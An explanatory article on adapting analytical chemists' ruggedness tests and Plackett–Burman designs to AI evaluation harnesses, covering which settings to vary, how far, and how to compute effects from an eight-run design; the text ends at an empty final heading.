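# Ruggedness testing of AI evaluations: varying the settings on purpose to see which ones change the score

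## What is a ruggedness test, and what does it ask of an AI evaluation?

A ruggedness test is a planned set of trials in which a laboratory changes the settings of a measuring procedure, usually by small amounts, to find out which of them affect the result. Analytical chemists have used such tests since the early 1960s, and they are now most common in the pharmaceutical industry. An AI evaluation is also a measuring procedure. The score depends both on the system being tested and on the evaluator's choices, such as how to word the prompt, how long to let the system work, and how to find the final answer in a page of output. A ruggedness test would show which of these choices change the score and how tightly evaluators need to control them.

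### Where the test comes from

Before a chemical method becomes a standard, several laboratories usually try it on the same materials in what chemists call a collaborative test. W. J. Youden, a chemist turned statistical consultant at the US National Bureau of Standards, saw that a method quite often gave closely matching results in the laboratory that devised it but scattered results in these tests.

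Youden explained why in two papers from 1961 and 1963, both in the National Bureau of Standards' *Precision Measurement and Calibration* (1969). The laboratory that devises a method settles into a routine and takes care never to vary it, and other laboratories settle into slightly different routines. An acid that should have a concentration of 1 mole per litre might be 0.95 in one laboratory and 1.03 in another. Repeat measurements agree well within each laboratory because it keeps using the same solution, and all the laboratories sincerely report that they followed the procedure. So nobody can tell from the trial which condition caused the disagreement. Youden also noted that, with such a method, laboratories tend to keep their rank from one material to the next, with one always near the top and another always near the bottom. He thought it "ridiculous" to conclude that all the laboratories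 were inadequate, and blamed the procedure.

Youden's remedy was for the laboratory that developed a method to vary the conditions itself before other laboratories tested it. It should change them by about as much as a chemist would expect them to differ between laboratories: 100 ml of solution in some trials and 110 ml in others, a wait of 30 minutes or of 40, a different lot of reagent. If the results stay about the same, the method is "rugged". If one condition turns out to matter, the laboratory can warn users to keep it within stated limits. Youden wanted every method to pass this test before a collaborative test began. The standards body ASTM International still has this rule. Under its *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2026), one laboratory normally does the test on uniform material before any study between laboratories.

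For example, the Association of Official Analytical Chemists (AOAC) had an official method for measuring rot in ground-up tomato products, in which an analyst stains the material, collects it on a sieve and examines it for rot fragments under a microscope. *Ruggedness Testing of the Official Method for Rot Fragments* reports two sets of tests covering nine conditions. Four concerned equipment: the type of balance, the design of the sieve, the width of the eye dropper and the magnification. The others were the amount of stain, the staining time, the number of portions examined, and two handling steps: how the analyst moved the stained material from beaker to sieve, and how the analyst washed it to the sieve's edge. A closer analysis of the stain and the two handling steps found that the handling steps, which a written method can easily leave to the analyst's habits, were significant sources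 of variability. The official method changed as a result.

### Ruggedness, robustness and the regulators

The definition of ruggedness that many chemists know comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), as it is now called, where regulators and drug manufacturers agree on technical requirements. *Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation* (Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues, 2006) quotes the ICH's definition of a procedure's ruggedness or robustness as its "capacity to remain unaffected by small, but deliberate variations" in its parameters. The two words are mostly synonyms, but "ruggedness" also has an older meaning. The United States Pharmacopeia, as quoted in LCGC Europe's *Robustness Tests* (2006), defined it as the agreement of results on the same sample across different laboratories, analysts, instruments, reagent lots and days. In that sense,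 ruggedness describes how much results scatter in ordinary use, without anyone changing a particular condition on purpose. Readers of older pharmaceutical papers have to check which sense the writer meant.

The ICH has since softened its wording. In the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), robustness is the capacity "to meet the expected performance criteria during normal use", and laboratories still test it by deliberate variation. Under the old definition, read literally, any shift counted against a procedure. A shift is now acceptable if the result is still good enough for its purpose. Food and wine chemists already had a similar standard. Under the International Organisation of Vine and Wine's *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (2005), permitted deviations should cause no "meaningful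 change", meaning none that takes the method outside the agreed limits of uncertainty. This is probably the better standard for AI too, because with enough test questions an evaluator can detect a shift far too small to affect anyone's decision.

The test has also moved earlier in a method's life. Laboratories used to do it near the end of validation, just before the collaborative test. Vander Heyden and colleagues point out that a method that failed then had to be redeveloped after most of the money had been spent. They also noted in 2006 that the ICH did not yet require the test and predicted that it would. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023) now includes robustness studies among the minimum elements of development. Both ICH guidelines took effect in the European Union in June 2024, and both usually place the test in development,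 before the validation study. A developer who has done the test during development need not repeat it, but should use the results in the "control strategy", the set of controls that keeps the procedure fit for use from day to day. For AI, the equivalent would be to test a benchmark's procedure before publishing the benchmark, instead of waiting for two teams to report different scores for the same model.

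### The steps

Vander Heyden and colleagues divide the work into nine steps. In outline:

1. Choose the settings to test, which statisticians call factors.
2. Choose the levels, meaning the values each setting will take in the test. There are usually two, written + and −, and for a quantity such as temperature they normally lie on either side of the nominal setting, the value that the written procedure prescribes.
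3. Choose the experimental design, a table giving the level of every setting in every run. A run is one execution of the whole procedure.
4. Write the experimental protocol, including the order of the runs.
5. Decide which results to record.
6. Carry out the runs.
7. Calculate the effect of each setting: the average result with the setting at + minus the average result with it at −.
8. Judge, from a graph or a statistical test, which effects are too large to put down to chance.
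9. Draw conclusions and, where necessary, improve the procedure.

In practice, the last step often means controlling a sensitive setting more tightly or writing a clearer instruction. Laboratories can also use the results to set limits for a system suitability check, a quick test during routine use of whether the equipment and procedure are working properly.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and turns its responses into a number. The tasks may be exam questions, such as those in GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, or longer jobs such as repairing a faulty program. The model is the system under test, and in most current evaluations it is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is all the software and settings used to present the tasks, run the model and score its responses. When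 a task takes many steps, the harness includes a scaffold, which lets the model act as an agent. The scaffold supplies tools and instructions, handles memory, and runs the loop that returns the result of each action to the model. (Some writers use "harness" for the scaffold alone.) A scorer marks each response, and the overall score is often the percentage of tasks the model got right.

Marking a model's answers can take several steps. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Olympiad-level mathematics problems, describes a five-stage automatic process supplemented by manual inspection. A function looks for the final answer in the required format, other steps strip formatting from the reference answer and stray spaces from the model's, and the comparison rule depends on the type of answer. Each stage involves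 a choice, and a different choice can cause a correct response to be marked wrong.

For open-ended tasks the scorer is often another language model, called a judge. A judge's configuration consists of the choice of model, the marking rubric and the prompt template. Evaluators rarely test this configuration systematically or report its reliability along with their results, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). Even a small setting can do damage that nobody sees. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the researchers had capped the judges' output at a length suited to writing down a score. Judges that reason at length before answering returned nothing, with no error message, so one judge dropped out of the panel but remained in the reported design. Youden would have recognised this situation, in which everyone believes they followed the procedure and the written account gives no clue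 to what went wrong.

A benchmark score is also much like the result of what chemists call an empirical method, where the procedure defines the quantity being measured. The amount of lead in a water sample exists whatever method a chemist uses to measure it, but a model has no accuracy on GSM8K apart from some prompt, some limit on output and some rule for reading the answer. Changing a setting may therefore define a slightly different quantity rather than introduce an error. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine guidelines suggest that, where no collaborative trial exists, a specially designed ruggedness study can give some estimate of how far laboratories using an empirical method would disagree. The parallel is imperfect, because people who cite a benchmark score usually want evidence of an ability that the model would also show under somebody else's harness. A score that holds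 only under one exact set of settings is of little use for that purpose.

### Two distinctions

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "robustness" to mean that a model still answers well when a question contains typing errors, irrelevant sentences or a deliberate trap. A ruggedness test checks whether the evaluation procedure is stable, so that two competent evaluators who make slightly different choices would get the same score. The same edit can serve either purpose. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), on models that can generate many words in parallel, includes a set of GSM8K prompt templates that differ only in individual words or characters. If a model's score changes from one template to another, a researcher may call the model fragile. An evaluator can instead conclude that the written procedure needs to prescribe the template, which requires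 no change to the model. When the scorer is itself a language model, its fragility counts as a fault in the procedure.

Changing settings deliberately is also different from repeating a test with nothing changed. Youden imagined a method that requires samples to spend an hour at 80°C and 60 per cent humidity. The laboratory that developed it actually uses 78°C and 55 per cent, and takes the samples out after 56 minutes. Its dozen results agree closely, but this proves only that the samples were alike. Similarly, running an AI evaluation ten times with the same prompt and limits shows how much the score varies because of randomness in the model's output. An evaluator needs that figure to judge whether an effect is real, but it doesn't show how a different prompt would have changed the score.

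### How far the method has reached AI

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published ruggedness test of an AI harness that uses Youden's scheme or the related Plackett–Burman designs, which test many settings at once in a few runs. One may well exist in an engineering report or a company's internal files.

The closest published work, *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026), looks for the prompt components that affect performance, with the aim of building a better prompt. It develops two-level designs for cases where every run must switch on the same number of components, and tests them on prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answering GSM8K questions. The components are reusable parts such as worked examples and instructions to check the answer. Each prompt contains a fixed number of them because long prompts can themselves make a model reason worse. An evaluator could run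 much the same experiment to learn which parts of a prompt the written procedure has to fix.

Researchers have also applied designs of this family to the training of models. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) screened five training settings of a small language model using half of the 32 possible combinations. At both training budgets it covered, four settings, including network depth and batch size, had effects that survived a correction for multiple testing. The effect of the fifth, which governs how the learning rate falls towards the end of training, did not survive. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a similar half-sized design, with two training runs for each of 16 combinations. Both papers studied models rather than harnesses, but a ruggedness test of a harness should produce the same kind of result as the first paper, a list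 of which settings matter and which apparently do not.

Most of the evidence about evaluation settings comes from grids and sweeps. In a grid, researchers run every combination of a few settings. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, for example, combines different types of prompt with four values of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In a sweep, researchers vary one setting and hold the rest fixed. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) reports a large sweep, with 100 prompt templates and 15 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), written for management researchers who use a language model to label text, recommends several small checks of the same kind, such as swapping the order of two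 options or rewording the prompt in at least three ways. These sweeps and checks change settings deliberately, as Youden wanted, but one at a time, which he considered wasteful. A grid avoids that problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 128 for seven settings at two levels each.

Using the chemists' designs on a harness is therefore a proposal, and one of Youden's cautions applies to it. He thought it safe to change several conditions at once because the changes were small, so the effect of one would hardly depend on the others. He generally advised against doing this with a procedure still being developed, since large changes seldom act independently. Replacing one scaffold with another is a large change. It is hard to say what would count as a small change to a prompt, because there is no scale for how close two wordings are, as there is for 100 ml and 110 ml.

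## Which settings should be varied, and how far?

A harness has dozens of settings, and a ruggedness test can cover only some of them. Vander Heyden and colleagues advise laboratories to pick settings that could plausibly affect the result and are most likely to change when a method moves to another laboratory, analyst or instrument. Many of these appear in the written procedure. Others are conditions of the surroundings, such as room temperature, which the procedure may never mention.

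An AI evaluation moves in the same way when a new team runs a benchmark with its own software and buys access to the model from its own provider, the company whose computers run it. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics calculations, lists six things an evaluator should be able to change separately: the task, the material the agent receives at the start, the model, the program that controls the agent, any extra tools, and the provider. It also records the computing environment and the limits on resources and cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI, adds finer settings in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). These include temperature, the model's reasoning effort, whether its safeguards are on, which judge marks the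 answers, and how the evaluator combines several attempts at one question.

To choose from such a list, evaluators could make a table like the one in *Robustness and ruggedness relation to LC-MS method development*, part of a University of Tartu course on a technique for identifying chemicals in complex samples. For each setting, the table shows how likely an uncontrolled change is and how large it might realistically be. The temperature of the separating column is unlikely to change, and the course suggests varying it by 5°C either way. The time spent extracting a substance from the sample is very likely to change, by perhaps 20 per cent. The course allows laboratories to replace these default figures with their own, as long as those are realistic.

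### Levels for quantities

Besides temperature, the numerical harness settings include the output-token limit (how many tokens, or word fragments, a model may produce), the context limit (how much text it can consider at once), the step limit (how many actions an agent may take) and the tool timeout (how long a tool may run before the harness stops it).

For a quantity, Vander Heyden and colleagues normally place the two levels at equal distances from the nominal setting, slightly further apart than the variation expected between laboratories. Most analysts choose the distance by judgement. The alternative is to estimate the uncertainty *u* with which a laboratory can set the quantity, and multiply it by a constant *k*:

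levels = nominal setting ± *k* × *u*

The default value of *k* is 5. If a procedure prescribes a pH of 6.8 and laboratories can set pH to within 0.02, the levels are 6.8 ± 5 × 0.02, or 6.7 and 6.9. Multiplying *u* by *k* allows for differences between laboratories and for any source of variation that the estimate of *u* left out.

An analyst can choose a smaller *k*, but each level is uncertain by *u*. With *k* = 2, the true levels lie between 1*u* and 3*u* from the nominal setting, one below it and one above. The two levels can't coincide, but either could touch the nominal setting's range, which runs from *u* below to *u* above. With *k* = 3, each level stays at least 2*u* from the nominal setting, outside that range. Vander Heyden and colleagues therefore treat 2 as the smallest value that separates the levels from each other, and 3 as the smallest that also separates them from the nominal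 setting.

The formula, applied literally, often gives no interval for a harness setting. A harness that requests a temperature of 0.5 requests exactly 0.5, so *u* is zero. Evaluators differ because they choose different values, so the natural substitute for *k* × *u* is the spread of values they use. The formula does work for settings whose effect depends on physical equipment. For example, a tool timeout of 60 seconds allows more work on a fast machine than on a slow one. If the same command takes 60 seconds, give or take 4, on the machines evaluators are likely to use, then *k* = 5 gives levels of 40 and 80 seconds.

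How an evaluator defines the quantity being varied also matters. Chemists can describe a buffer solution by the amounts of its two ingredients or by its acidity and ionic strength, and Vander Heyden and colleagues prefer the second description when the aim is to interpret the effects physically. Similarly, a step limit and a token limit per step together cap the total amount of text an agent can produce. An evaluator who suspects that this total affects the score should make it one of the settings.

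Sometimes the interval should be uneven around the prescribed setting. In Vander Heyden and colleagues' example, a procedure prescribes a column temperature of 35°C, but laboratories without a column oven will work at room temperature, so the sensible levels are about 20°C and 40°C. They admit this is not a small change, but the test is meant to cover the changes that occur in practice. If every user will have an oven, 30°C and 40°C are enough.

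Output-token limits are a similar case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some providers allow fewer, and others cut answers off below the limit they advertise. The low level should therefore match the lowest limit among the providers the written procedure permits, while the high level only needs to be a little above nominal. If the procedure rules out the restrictive providers, the interval can be narrower. Temperature needs an uneven interval whenever the nominal setting is 0, because it can't go lower.

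### Levels for kinds

The prompt template, extraction rule, scaffold and provider are categories, so their options don't fall on a scale. For settings like these, Vander Heyden and colleagues compare the nominal option with an alternative. Their worked example compares the prescribed make of column with one from another manufacturer. They warn that the result holds only for the two columns tested, because nobody knows whether those two are extreme or typical. An evaluator who finds no difference between two providers therefore can't conclude that the choice of provider is unimportant, since a third might give a different score. This is a good reason to pick an alternative that many people use.

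Some combinations of settings can't exist. A chemist can't vary a column's manufacturer and its batch as two separate settings, because each batch comes from only one manufacturer. Evaluation harnesses also have many impossible combinations. Likelihood scoring, which picks the option that the model rates most probable, produces no text, so there is nothing for an extraction rule to process. Each scaffold has its own built-in tools, so a choice between two file editors may make sense in only one scaffold.

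The most dangerous combinations of settings are those that fail but appear to work. Epoch AI reached some models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's open models, and performance was the same at all three effort levels. A ruggedness test run that way would have made reasoning effort seem not to affect the score, when in fact the setting had never changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends small trial runs before any full evaluation. In a ruggedness test, these should cover every level of each setting and confirm that the change reached the model.

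### What evaluators actually do

Evaluators can use levels already found in existing evaluation software. Epoch AI compared how four popular software libraries run GPQA-Diamond. All four use the same questions and the same four answer choices, but any two of them differ in at least one other setting. One difference is the system message, a standing instruction the model receives before the question.

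| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Required form of the answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None stated | None | 0.0 (models reached through a provider) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | A letter as the final answer | None | 1.0 |
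| Groq's openbench | No | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

For temperature, the comparison suggests levels of 0.0 and 1.0, on either side of a nominal 0.5. It also provides pairs of templates to test. The simple-evals and openbench templates are almost identical except for the request to think step by step, so comparing them would isolate the effect of that request. The lm-evaluation-harness and gpt-oss templates differ in several ways, so comparing them would show whether the template matters, but not which part is responsible.

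The comparison shows that competent people make these choices differently, which is the reason for putting a setting into the test. But four libraries are a small sample, users can override the defaults, and the lm-evaluation-harness also contains other templates for the same benchmark. A difference in practice also doesn't prove a difference in scores. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one model, it could not tell the differences in score from chance.

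The table below applies the Tartu pattern to a harness. The ratings and levels are suggestions, and an evaluator should replace them after looking at how people run the benchmark.

| Setting | Type | Likelihood of a difference between evaluators | Levels to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Quantity | High | The lowest and highest common defaults |
| Output-token limit | Quantity | High | The lowest limit among permitted providers; a little above nominal |
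| Context limit | Quantity | Medium | The shortest permitted provider limit; nominal |
| Step limit | Quantity | Medium | 20 per cent below and above nominal |
| Tool timeout | Quantity | High, because machines differ in speed | Nominal ± *k* × the measured variation in running time |
| Prompt template | Kind | High | Nominal; a template from another library |
| Extraction rule | Kind | High | Nominal; a rule from another library |
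| Scaffold | Kind | High, unless the benchmark supplies one | Nominal; a widely used alternative |
| Model provider | Kind | High for open models | The developer's own service; a popular outside provider |

### When is a change of wording small?

Counting changed characters would not supply the missing scale for wording, since deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit.

The main way to choose settings is to include any configuration that a competent evaluator would defend, however large the change. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, used this principle to choose 26 configurations and tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions. Combining four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options gave 24 of the configurations, and the other two used a form of likelihood scoring that option order can't affect. All 26 have counterparts in published evaluations, and Parupudi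 designed none of them to make a model fail. Configurations designed for that purpose would show only that a determined attacker can change a score.

The weakness is that people disagree about which settings are defensible, and that disagreement can change the result. Parupudi concedes that the choice of grid is a judgement, and that a reader who rejects likelihood scoring for chat models would drop two configurations and see a smaller effect. Those two configurations account for much of the effect that Parupudi attributes to the scoring method, and they include the lowest-scoring configuration in the grid.

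Social scientists have argued about the same problem in multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a data analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complain that researchers call choices arbitrary without checking. They distinguish choices whose alternatives are equivalent, choices where one alternative is better or answers a different question, and choices where nobody yet knows. Wrongly treating even a few choices as arbitrary can fill an analysis with unjustified combinations. Five choices with two alternatives each give 32 combinations, and if one alternative is better for each choice, only one of the 32 (3 per cent) is fully justified.

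Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, also warn against the opposite error, testing many alternatives that barely differ. An analyst with a billion data points could drop a different one near the average in each of a million runs, and the nearly identical results would look impressively stable. Fifty prompt templates that differ only in punctuation would mislead in the same way. Linde and colleagues want independent experts to check the alternatives before anyone runs the analysis and remove the nonsensical and redundant ones. Benchmark developers could do this with little effort by publishing their list of levels in advance and asking another team to shorten it.

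All this advice carries over to ruggedness testing, with one exception. A multiverse analysis usually aims at a trustworthy conclusion, so it should exclude inferior alternatives. A ruggedness test aims to find out why evaluators disagree, and evaluators do sometimes use inferior rules. Youden wanted chemists to test deviations such as acid of the wrong strength because they happen, even though no chemist would defend them. It is therefore better to ask whether a competent evaluator would plausibly use a setting while following the written procedure than whether they would defend it. That question is also easier to answer, because surveys like Epoch AI's supply evidence. If a poor extraction rule is in wide use, it belongs in the test, and if it has a large effect, the benchmark's developers should prescribe a better one. Including a poor rule that nobody uses would only do harm, because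 each level in a typical two-level design appears in half of the runs. A hopeless rule would therefore lower half of the scores and could hide the effects of other settings.

### Changes that make it a different test

Evaluators also disagree about whether an agent may search the web, but this setting doesn't belong in the same test as temperature. Epoch AI points out that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or a site that reproduces its problems. The score then partly measures how well the agent finds answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests disabling internet access where it isn't essential. Menzo and colleagues switched off the built-in web tools in some of their configurations so that agents couldn't use them to look up existing solutions.

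*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that when alternative data analyses don't all estimate the same quantity, their results may differ for that reason. An evaluation can have the same problem even if the question and marking scheme stay fixed. The physics benchmark in *HEPTABENCH* has three versions that ask for the same result and use the same marking scheme. In one, the agent must carry out the whole calculation. In the other two, it receives some of the intermediate results, so a high score is evidence only that it can do the remaining steps.

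A setting should be tested separately, with separate results, if changing it means people would have to describe the score differently. For example, "solves 60 per cent of the tasks" becomes a different claim if the agent had ten attempts at each task, or if the evaluator had turned the model's safeguards off. With numerical settings, the shift can be gradual. Cutting an output limit from 32,000 tokens to 30,000 leaves the task much as it was, but a limit of 500 would turn a reasoning test into a test of answering briefly. Levels taken from real practice usually won't change what is being tested, though this isn't guaranteed.

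Which settings to vary also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, scoring should always be comparable across models, but whether prompts need to be identical depends on the goal. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may tailor the prompt to each model. The written procedure then specifies how to find a prompt, and the settings to vary include how long the evaluator may search. Scoring remains comparable when a ruggedness test varies the extraction rule or the judge, as long as every model gets the same one within a run.

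### What to record in each run

An evaluator can miss a setting's effect by looking only at a score, or only at a comparison between scores. Chemists often calculate the content of a sample by dividing its instrument reading by the reading of a reference standard. If a setting raises both readings by the same proportion, the calculated content doesn't change, which hides the effect. Vander Heyden and colleagues therefore prefer to examine the readings as well as the content. The gap between two models' scores can hide an effect in the same way. If a shorter output limit lowers both scores by four points, the gap stays the same. That is reassuring for someone choosing between the models, but the drop still matters to anyone comparing either score with a safety threshold or last year's result. An evaluator should record both scores and the gap.

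The models' ranking is worth recording because leaderboards print it, but only alongside the gap between their scores. In Parupudi's grid, each of four models came first under at least one configuration. Two of them did so only once, one by a single question out of 3,679 and the other by three.

Evaluators also need to know why an answer earned no credit. Parupudi recorded only whether each answer was correct and left it to future work to separate wrong answers from those the harness could not read. A large effect of the scoring method could therefore mean either that models lack the knowledge or that they ignore the required format. Linde and colleagues counted unusable answers when they used language models to sort sentences from German politicians. Gemma 3 failed to give a usable label for less than 1 per cent of the texts under every configuration, while Teuken could fail on more than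 half. The failures were also unevenly spread across the political parties the study was comparing. Unreadable answers in a benchmark might similarly cluster in one model or in the hardest questions, so the evaluator should record their share for each model and be able to trace them to individual questions.

Evaluators should count timeouts, cut-off outputs and provider errors separately. Epoch AI encountered all of these when it tested providers, as well as empty responses and models that repeated the same passage until they reached the token limit. In that experiment, it retried each question up to three times after an error before counting it as a failure, because it wanted to measure reliability too. For its public results, it normally resolves errors before reporting a score. The number of retries and the treatment of errors are therefore also settings, and readers need to know them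 to interpret a score.

A shift in one of these counts does not by itself mean that the procedure has failed. Vander Heyden and colleagues judged the method in their worked example robust because none of the settings had a significant effect on the measured amounts at the 5 per cent level, although several changed how well the instrument separated the substances. By the same standard, an evaluation would count as robust to a template that raises the share of unreadable answers from 1 to 2 per cent but does not change the score.

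An evaluator who keeps the full outputs can also try several extraction rules on the same answers without running the model again. Menzo and colleagues save the files an agent produces, its sequence of actions and the evidence behind each mark, so that they can mark old runs under new criteria. An evaluator can test likelihood scoring this way only if the harness also saved the probabilities of the options, and a new judge still has to read every answer.

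## How can eight runs test seven settings?

If each setting has two levels, eight runs cover every combination of only three settings, and each additional setting doubles the number of runs. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The three settings were whether the agent had a specialised translation model, feedback from Lean's compiler, and search tools. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested five parts of a scaffold, such as planning and memory, and needed 32 configurations.

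Most of the effort in running a full seven-setting grid goes into measuring interactions, in which one setting's effect depends on the level of another. Dejaegher and Vander Heyden, writing in LCGC Europe, list the 127 effects that the grid's 128 runs can estimate. Only seven are main effects, meaning the effects of single settings averaged over the levels of the others. The other 120 are interactions. A ruggedness test is mainly meant to estimate the seven main effects, and eight results are just enough to calculate those and an overall average. R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that use the results this way in 1946. These designs mix interactions into the main effects, but this distorts the estimates little as long as the interactions are small.

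### Building the table

The eight-run design starts from one row of signs:

+ + + − + − −

The second row is the first row with every sign shifted one place to the right and the last sign moved to the front, which gives − + + + − + −. Five more shifts produce rows three to seven, and the eighth row is all minus signs. Each row is a run, and each column, labelled A to G, represents one setting.

The table below shows the complete design. The scores in the last column are invented for an example in which an evaluator tests an agent's harness and records the percentage of tasks the agent completes.

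| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 75 |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 69 |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | 69 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 69 |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | 75 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | 65 |
| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | 73 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 65 |

Every column has four plus signs and four minus signs. Because of the shifting, each sign of the starting row lands in every column once over the first seven rows, so each column gets four pluses and three minuses. The last row adds the fourth minus.

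The columns are also balanced against each other. In any two columns, each of the four possible pairs of signs (++, +−, −+ and −−) occurs in exactly two runs. So in the four runs where one setting is at +, every other setting is at + twice and at − twice. The same holds in the four runs where the first setting is at −. Statisticians call such a design orthogonal.

ASTM International advises laboratories to carry out the runs in random order, not in the order of the rows, so that a gradual change in the surroundings is less likely to look like the effect of a setting. Each run should also use the same tasks, because a run with easier tasks would raise the average for every setting that was at + in it.

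### Calculating an effect

For a design with *N* runs, the effect of a setting X is

effect of X = (sum of results with X at +) ÷ (*N*/2) − (sum of results with X at −) ÷ (*N*/2)

In the example, B is the answer-extraction rule. The strict rule (−) accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, and the lenient rule (+) also accepts it elsewhere in the output. Runs 1, 2, 5 and 7 used the lenient rule and scored 75, 69, 75 and 73, an average of 73. Runs 3, 4, 6 and 8 used the strict rule and scored 69, 69, 65 and 65, an average of 67. The effect of B is 73 − 67 = +6 percentage points.

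The same eight scores, grouped differently, give the other six effects.

| Setting | − | + | Mean at + | Mean at − | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompt template | Nominal | Alternative | 70.5 | 69.5 | +1 |
| B: answer extraction | Strict | Lenient | 73 | 67 | +6 |
| C: tool timeout | Short | Long | 69.5 | 70.5 | −1 |
| D: temperature | Low | High | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| E: output-token limit | Low | High | 72 | 68 | +4 |
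| F: context limit | Low | High | 69.5 | 70.5 | −1 |
| G: retry after a failed call | No | Yes | 70.5 | 69.5 | +1 |

Answer extraction and the output-token limit have the largest apparent effects, but the evaluator needs a measure of chance variation before calling any of the effects real.

It may seem odd that the evaluator can compare lenient with strict extraction when six other settings kept changing. The balance between columns makes this possible. Here are the scores again, sorted by extraction rule and output-token limit:

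| | High token limit | Low token limit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient extraction | 75, 75 | 69, 73 | 73 |
| Strict extraction | 69, 69 | 65, 65 | 67 |

The higher token limit adds 4 points. Two of the four lenient runs and two of the four strict runs used it, so it raised both averages by 2 points and canceled out when the evaluator subtracted one from the other. The other five settings cancel in the same way. If all four lenient runs had used the high limit and all four strict runs the low one, the difference would have been 10 points, and the evaluator could not have told how much of it was due to extraction.

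The effect of a single setting can be seen only in the averages, because any two runs in the table differ in exactly four settings. The score gap between run 1 and run 2, for instance, could come from the template, the temperature or either of the two limits.

Chemists have used this table to revise published methods. An earlier edition of ASTM International's standard describes a test of seven conditions in a method for nickel–titanium alloys that recover their shape when heated. The method measures the temperature at which an alloy changes. The experimenters did each of the eight runs twice and averaged each pair of results. Raising the bending strain on the specimen from 2 to 4 per cent changed the result by 14.8°C, cooling the metal in water instead of air changed it by 7.9°C, and a warmer bath changed it by 6.2°C. The spacing of the supports had almost no effect. Further tests on bending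 strain and bath temperature led to tighter limits on both. The permitted strain went from 2–4 per cent to 2–2.5 per cent, and the maximum bath temperature fell from −40°C to −55°C. The cooling method was left alone despite its large effect, because it was part of preparing the sample and the written method did not cover it.

### Changing one setting at a time

The evaluator could instead use the eight runs for one baseline, with every setting at −, and seven runs that each change a single setting to +. The effect of a setting would then be the score from its run minus the baseline score. This plan is easier to explain, but its estimates are twice as uncertain.

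Suppose that repeated runs of one configuration scatter with a standard deviation of *s*. When an evaluator subtracts one independent result from another, their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations, add up. An effect measured one at a time is the difference between two single runs:

variance = *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*², so the standard error is √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*

In the eight-run design, an effect is the difference between two averages. Averaging four independent results divides the variance by four:

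variance = *s*²/4 + *s*²/4 = *s*²/2, so the standard error is about 0.71*s*

Vander Heyden and colleagues show that the standard error of an effect estimated from *N* runs is √(4*s*²/*N*), or 2*s*/√*N*. With eight runs and an *s* of 1 point, the standard error of each effect is 0.7 points instead of 1.4.

The eight-run plan is more precise because it uses every score to estimate all seven effects. In the one-at-a-time plan, each run apart from the baseline helps estimate only one effect. That plan would need at least 27 runs to reach a standard error of 0.71*s*: six of the baseline and three for each setting.

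An error in the shared baseline run also affects all seven comparisons. If that run comes out 2 points low, every setting's effect will look 2 points too high. In the eight-run design, a 2-point error in any one run moves each effect by only half a point.

Changing one setting at a time also measures each setting's effect only with the others at baseline, whereas the balanced design measures it across a mix of their values. The mix is closer to what worries a benchmark's developer, because another team's harness will probably differ in several ways at once.

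The older approach does have a practical advantage. If one of its seven single-change runs fails, the evaluator loses only one effect. If a run fails in the eight-run design, only seven scores remain for calculating eight quantities, so none of the seven effects can be calculated in the usual way. The evaluator has to repeat the missing run, which is usually easy with software but may not be if the provider has since withdrawn or replaced the model.

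### Twelve runs and dummy factors

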